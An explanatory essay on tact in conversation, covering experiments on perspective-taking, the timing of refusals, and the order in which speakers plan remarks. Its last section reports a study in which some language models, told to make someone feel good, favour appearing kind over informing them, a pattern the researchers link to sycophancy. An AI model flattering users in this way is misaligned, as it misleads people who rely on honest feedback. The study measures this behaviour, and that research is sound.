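Tact often depends on keeping track of what the hearer knows. Suppose two people walked out of a colleague's talk and she didn't notice. If a friend tries to encourage her by saying "Nearly everyone stayed to the end", he also tells her that somebody left.

An experiment by William Horton and Boaz Keysar, described on the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground*, tested a much simpler version of this problem. Speakers had to identify a shape, such as the larger of two triangles, for a partner. Sometimes the partner could see both triangles, so "the big triangle" was helpful. At other times only the speaker could see the smaller one, so "the triangle" was enough, and *big* referred to a comparison that the partner couldn't make.

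When speakers had plenty of time, they said *big* only if their partner could see both triangles. Under time pressure, what the partner could see no longer made a difference. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, concluded that speakers first plan from their own point of view and then check the plan against what the hearer knows, a step that a speaker in a hurry would skip.

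Other researchers think that speakers can use what they know about the hearer from the start, along with everything else that affects their choice of words. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe the disagreement as one about how the whole system for planning speech is built. Horton himself later took a position between the two views. In *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, Horton and Gerrig (2005) argue that speakers adapt to a hearer whenever they recall the relevant facts in time.

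In their experiment, 24 speakers described pictures of animals to two partners in turn. Half of the speakers described different kinds of animal to each partner, for example only birds and dogs to one and only fish and frogs to the other. The rest described some of each kind to both, which made it harder to remember who had seen which picture. Then every speaker described all 16 pictures to each partner. A partner who already knew a picture might need only "the firecracker bird", while one who didn't needed a full description. Speakers adjusted their descriptions more to the partner's experience when they had described different kinds of animal to each partner. On this account, a friend who discussed the walkout with several people at the talk might easily forget that the speaker herself hadn't heard about it.

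Critics have also questioned whether such tasks measure a failure to consider the other person. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* reports the objection that the tasks put artificially high demands on attention. For example, a bright shape next to the target is hard to ignore, regardless of who can see it. Later estimates of the bias vary widely. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* compares results in which speakers almost always allowed for the listener's view with a reanalysis of other results, which found a moderate bias towards the speaker's own view. Grodner and Adler conclude that descriptions are extremely sensitive to what the listener needs, within the limits of the speaker's mental capacity.

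Trying harder doesn't reliably help speakers keep a secret. In the experiments reported in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, speakers who were told to consider their partner's view still gave away private information, even though the task was easy. In a 2012 study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch (also described on the University of Edinburgh page), speakers could earn points or cash by keeping a hidden object secret. The reward made them more likely to give the object away by saying *big*.

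The evidence doesn't settle whether people always start from their own point of view, but it suggests that adapting to a hearer can take time or effort, and that a speaker in a hurry may reveal what they meant to hide. The experiments were about shapes and animals, so the findings may not extend to feelings. If they do, deciding "I mustn't mention the walkout" may be a poor plan because it keeps the walkout in mind, and the friend would do better to decide what to talk about instead.

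### Delays before unwelcome answers

Speakers could gain time to plan a tactful answer by pausing before they give it. Researchers who study recorded conversations have long reported that people accept invitations quickly and refuse them after a delay, often with a *well* and an excuse.

Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, timed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests and suggestions in telephone calls. People accepted in 123 cases and did not accept in 72. The most common delay before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both kinds of reply, but 25 per cent of refusals began after more than 700 milliseconds, compared with 9 per cent of acceptances. A few very late refusals can raise the average enough to make refusals look slow in general.

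The delay depended more on how people worded their reply than on whether they said yes or no. Plain acceptances most often came after about 275 milliseconds, but acceptances with a reservation, such as "Yes, as far as I know", came after about 500. Flat refusals were the fastest and typically began just before the other person had finished. Refusals with softer wording most often came after about 325 milliseconds, and more than a quarter took over 800.

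A fast, flat refusal can even be tactful. In one call, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as a small reward for a favour. Joy starts to refuse while Leslie is still in the middle of a word, exclaiming "for goodness sake" and saying she doesn't want anything. Kendrick and Torreira suggest that accepting could have made the favour look selfish. If Joy had hesitated, Leslie might have thought she was tempted.

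Many speakers also take a breath or say *well* or *um* before they start their answer. Over 40 per cent of refusals began with an audible breath, compared with 16 per cent of acceptances. Of the replies that began with *well*, 78 per cent were refusals. If the answer is taken to start at the first word after any *well* or *um*, refusals most often started after about 600 milliseconds, twice as long as acceptances. So people who refuse don't usually stay silent for longer, but they do take longer to start their answer.

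### Planning or a warning

The delay could be a symptom of planning, since a softened refusal with an excuse takes more work than "Yes, sure". It could also be a signal that warns the hearer of bad news. The same dispute exists about *um* and *uh*. Corps notes that people hesitate more when a picture has several possible names, which fits the idea that hesitation is a symptom. But speakers may notice they are having trouble and say *um* to let the listener know, so hesitation could still be a signal.

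Listeners treat the delay as informative. In one recorded conversation, somebody asks "D'they have a good cook there?" and gets no answer for 1.7 seconds. The questioner then tries "Nothing special?", which lets the other person agree by saying "No" rather than contradict the questioner.

For *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (2015), Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch listeners as they heard requests and invitations from real telephone calls. The researchers had added a *yes* or *no* from elsewhere in the recordings, 300 or 1,000 milliseconds after the question. After the shorter gap, *no* produced a stronger response than *yes*, of the kind that unexpected words produce. After the longer gap this difference disappeared, so the listeners no longer seemed to expect a *yes*. A second, later brain response was stronger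 for *no* at both delays, which the researchers interpret as the extra work of dealing with an unwelcome answer. A pause may therefore make a refusal less surprising, though listeners still seem to find it unwelcome.

A pause is an ambiguous signal, however. People also pause when they are unsure of a fact, and Bögels and colleagues cite evidence that people pause longer before lying. The relationship between the speakers matters too, as the title of *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* indicates.

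The delay is probably both a symptom of planning and a signal to the hearer. Even people who say yes take longer if they add a reservation, which suggests that they are planning their wording. But those people are often reluctant too, so the telephone calls can't separate the two explanations. Hearers can also learn something from a delay even if the speaker didn't intend it as a message. Researchers could ask people to memorise a polite refusal before hearing an invitation. If people still paused before saying it, planning couldn't be the whole reason for the delay.

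### What has to come first

Speakers can plan some parts of a tactful remark later than others. The table shows when each decision seems to be needed and how good the evidence is.

| Decision | When the speaker needs it | What experiments show | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aim, such as to inform, to comfort or both | Before the opening | The aim changes which answer people choose | That it has to come first |
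| What to leave unsaid | Before any phrase that would give it away | Speakers in a hurry stop allowing for what a partner can see | That the same is true of hurtful facts |
| How direct to be | Before the first blunt or softening word | Nothing direct about timing, though qualified replies start later in recorded calls | The order, which follows from where English puts words like *wasn't* |
| Most of the wording | A word or phrase at a time | People describing pictures choose many words after they start | That this also works for delicate remarks |

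The last row has important exceptions, such as the word *first* in "The first half was very clear". The colleague has to decide what to do about the second half before he says *first*, but he can wait to choose between *clear* and *easy to follow* until he gets there.

Speakers can also change their aim partway through. Ann may start off meaning to be frank, see that Bob looks disappointed, and decide to talk about the one good line. Early planning is most valuable when the first few words could hurt the other person, or when the speaker can't see their reaction, as in a letter.

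### Tact and flattery in language models

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the same formula to the answers of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used stories like Bob's, with ratings from 1 to 5 stars, and had each model choose one of the eight possible answers. Some models wrote no reasoning before answering, while others wrote a small or medium amount.

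When the instructions didn't mention an aim, the models that reasoned came across as more concerned with honesty. On a scale from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty, the mixture they projected was 0.23 higher with a little reasoning and 0.21 higher with a medium amount, and the difference between these increases was too small to be reliable. The models' underlying weights were less consistent: Anthropic's reasoning model put more weight on informing and less on the hearer's feelings, but Google's models showed no reliable change in either.

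Reasoning had a different effect when the models were instructed to make somebody feel good rather than give informative feedback. The models then put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on either informing the person or actually making them feel good. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The shift was largest between the models that didn't reason and those that reasoned a little.

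In this study, reasoning didn't make answers generally more considerate or more flattering. It seemed to strengthen whichever tendency the model already had. This makes sense if reasoning is a way of planning, since more time to prepare can also improve flattery. When instructed to be both kind and informative, all the models projected a more even balance of the two than they did by default. Instructions changed the models' answers much more than people's, so a careless instruction may harm a model's tact more than a person's.

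The comparison has a serious weakness because, for Google and OpenAI, the versions with and without reasoning were different models, such as GPT-4o and o4-mini. Differences in training could therefore explain part of the result. All the models are now old. They also chose from a list, with the speaker's opinion already given, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model avoid an awkward opening in a reply of its own. A model can also fit the pattern that the researchers call sycophancy without being sycophantic. The researchers suggest checking the pattern on models deliberately trained to flatter.

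A model's default aim comes from its training. Murthy and colleagues also trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on examples of preferred answers and tracked how they changed. Models trained on examples chosen for being helpful and harmless gave more weight to the hearer's feelings than models trained on examples chosen mainly for truthfulness and following instructions. Most of the change came in the first quarter of this training. But whichever examples they used, Qwen still gave more weight to informing the hearer, and Llama to making a good impression.
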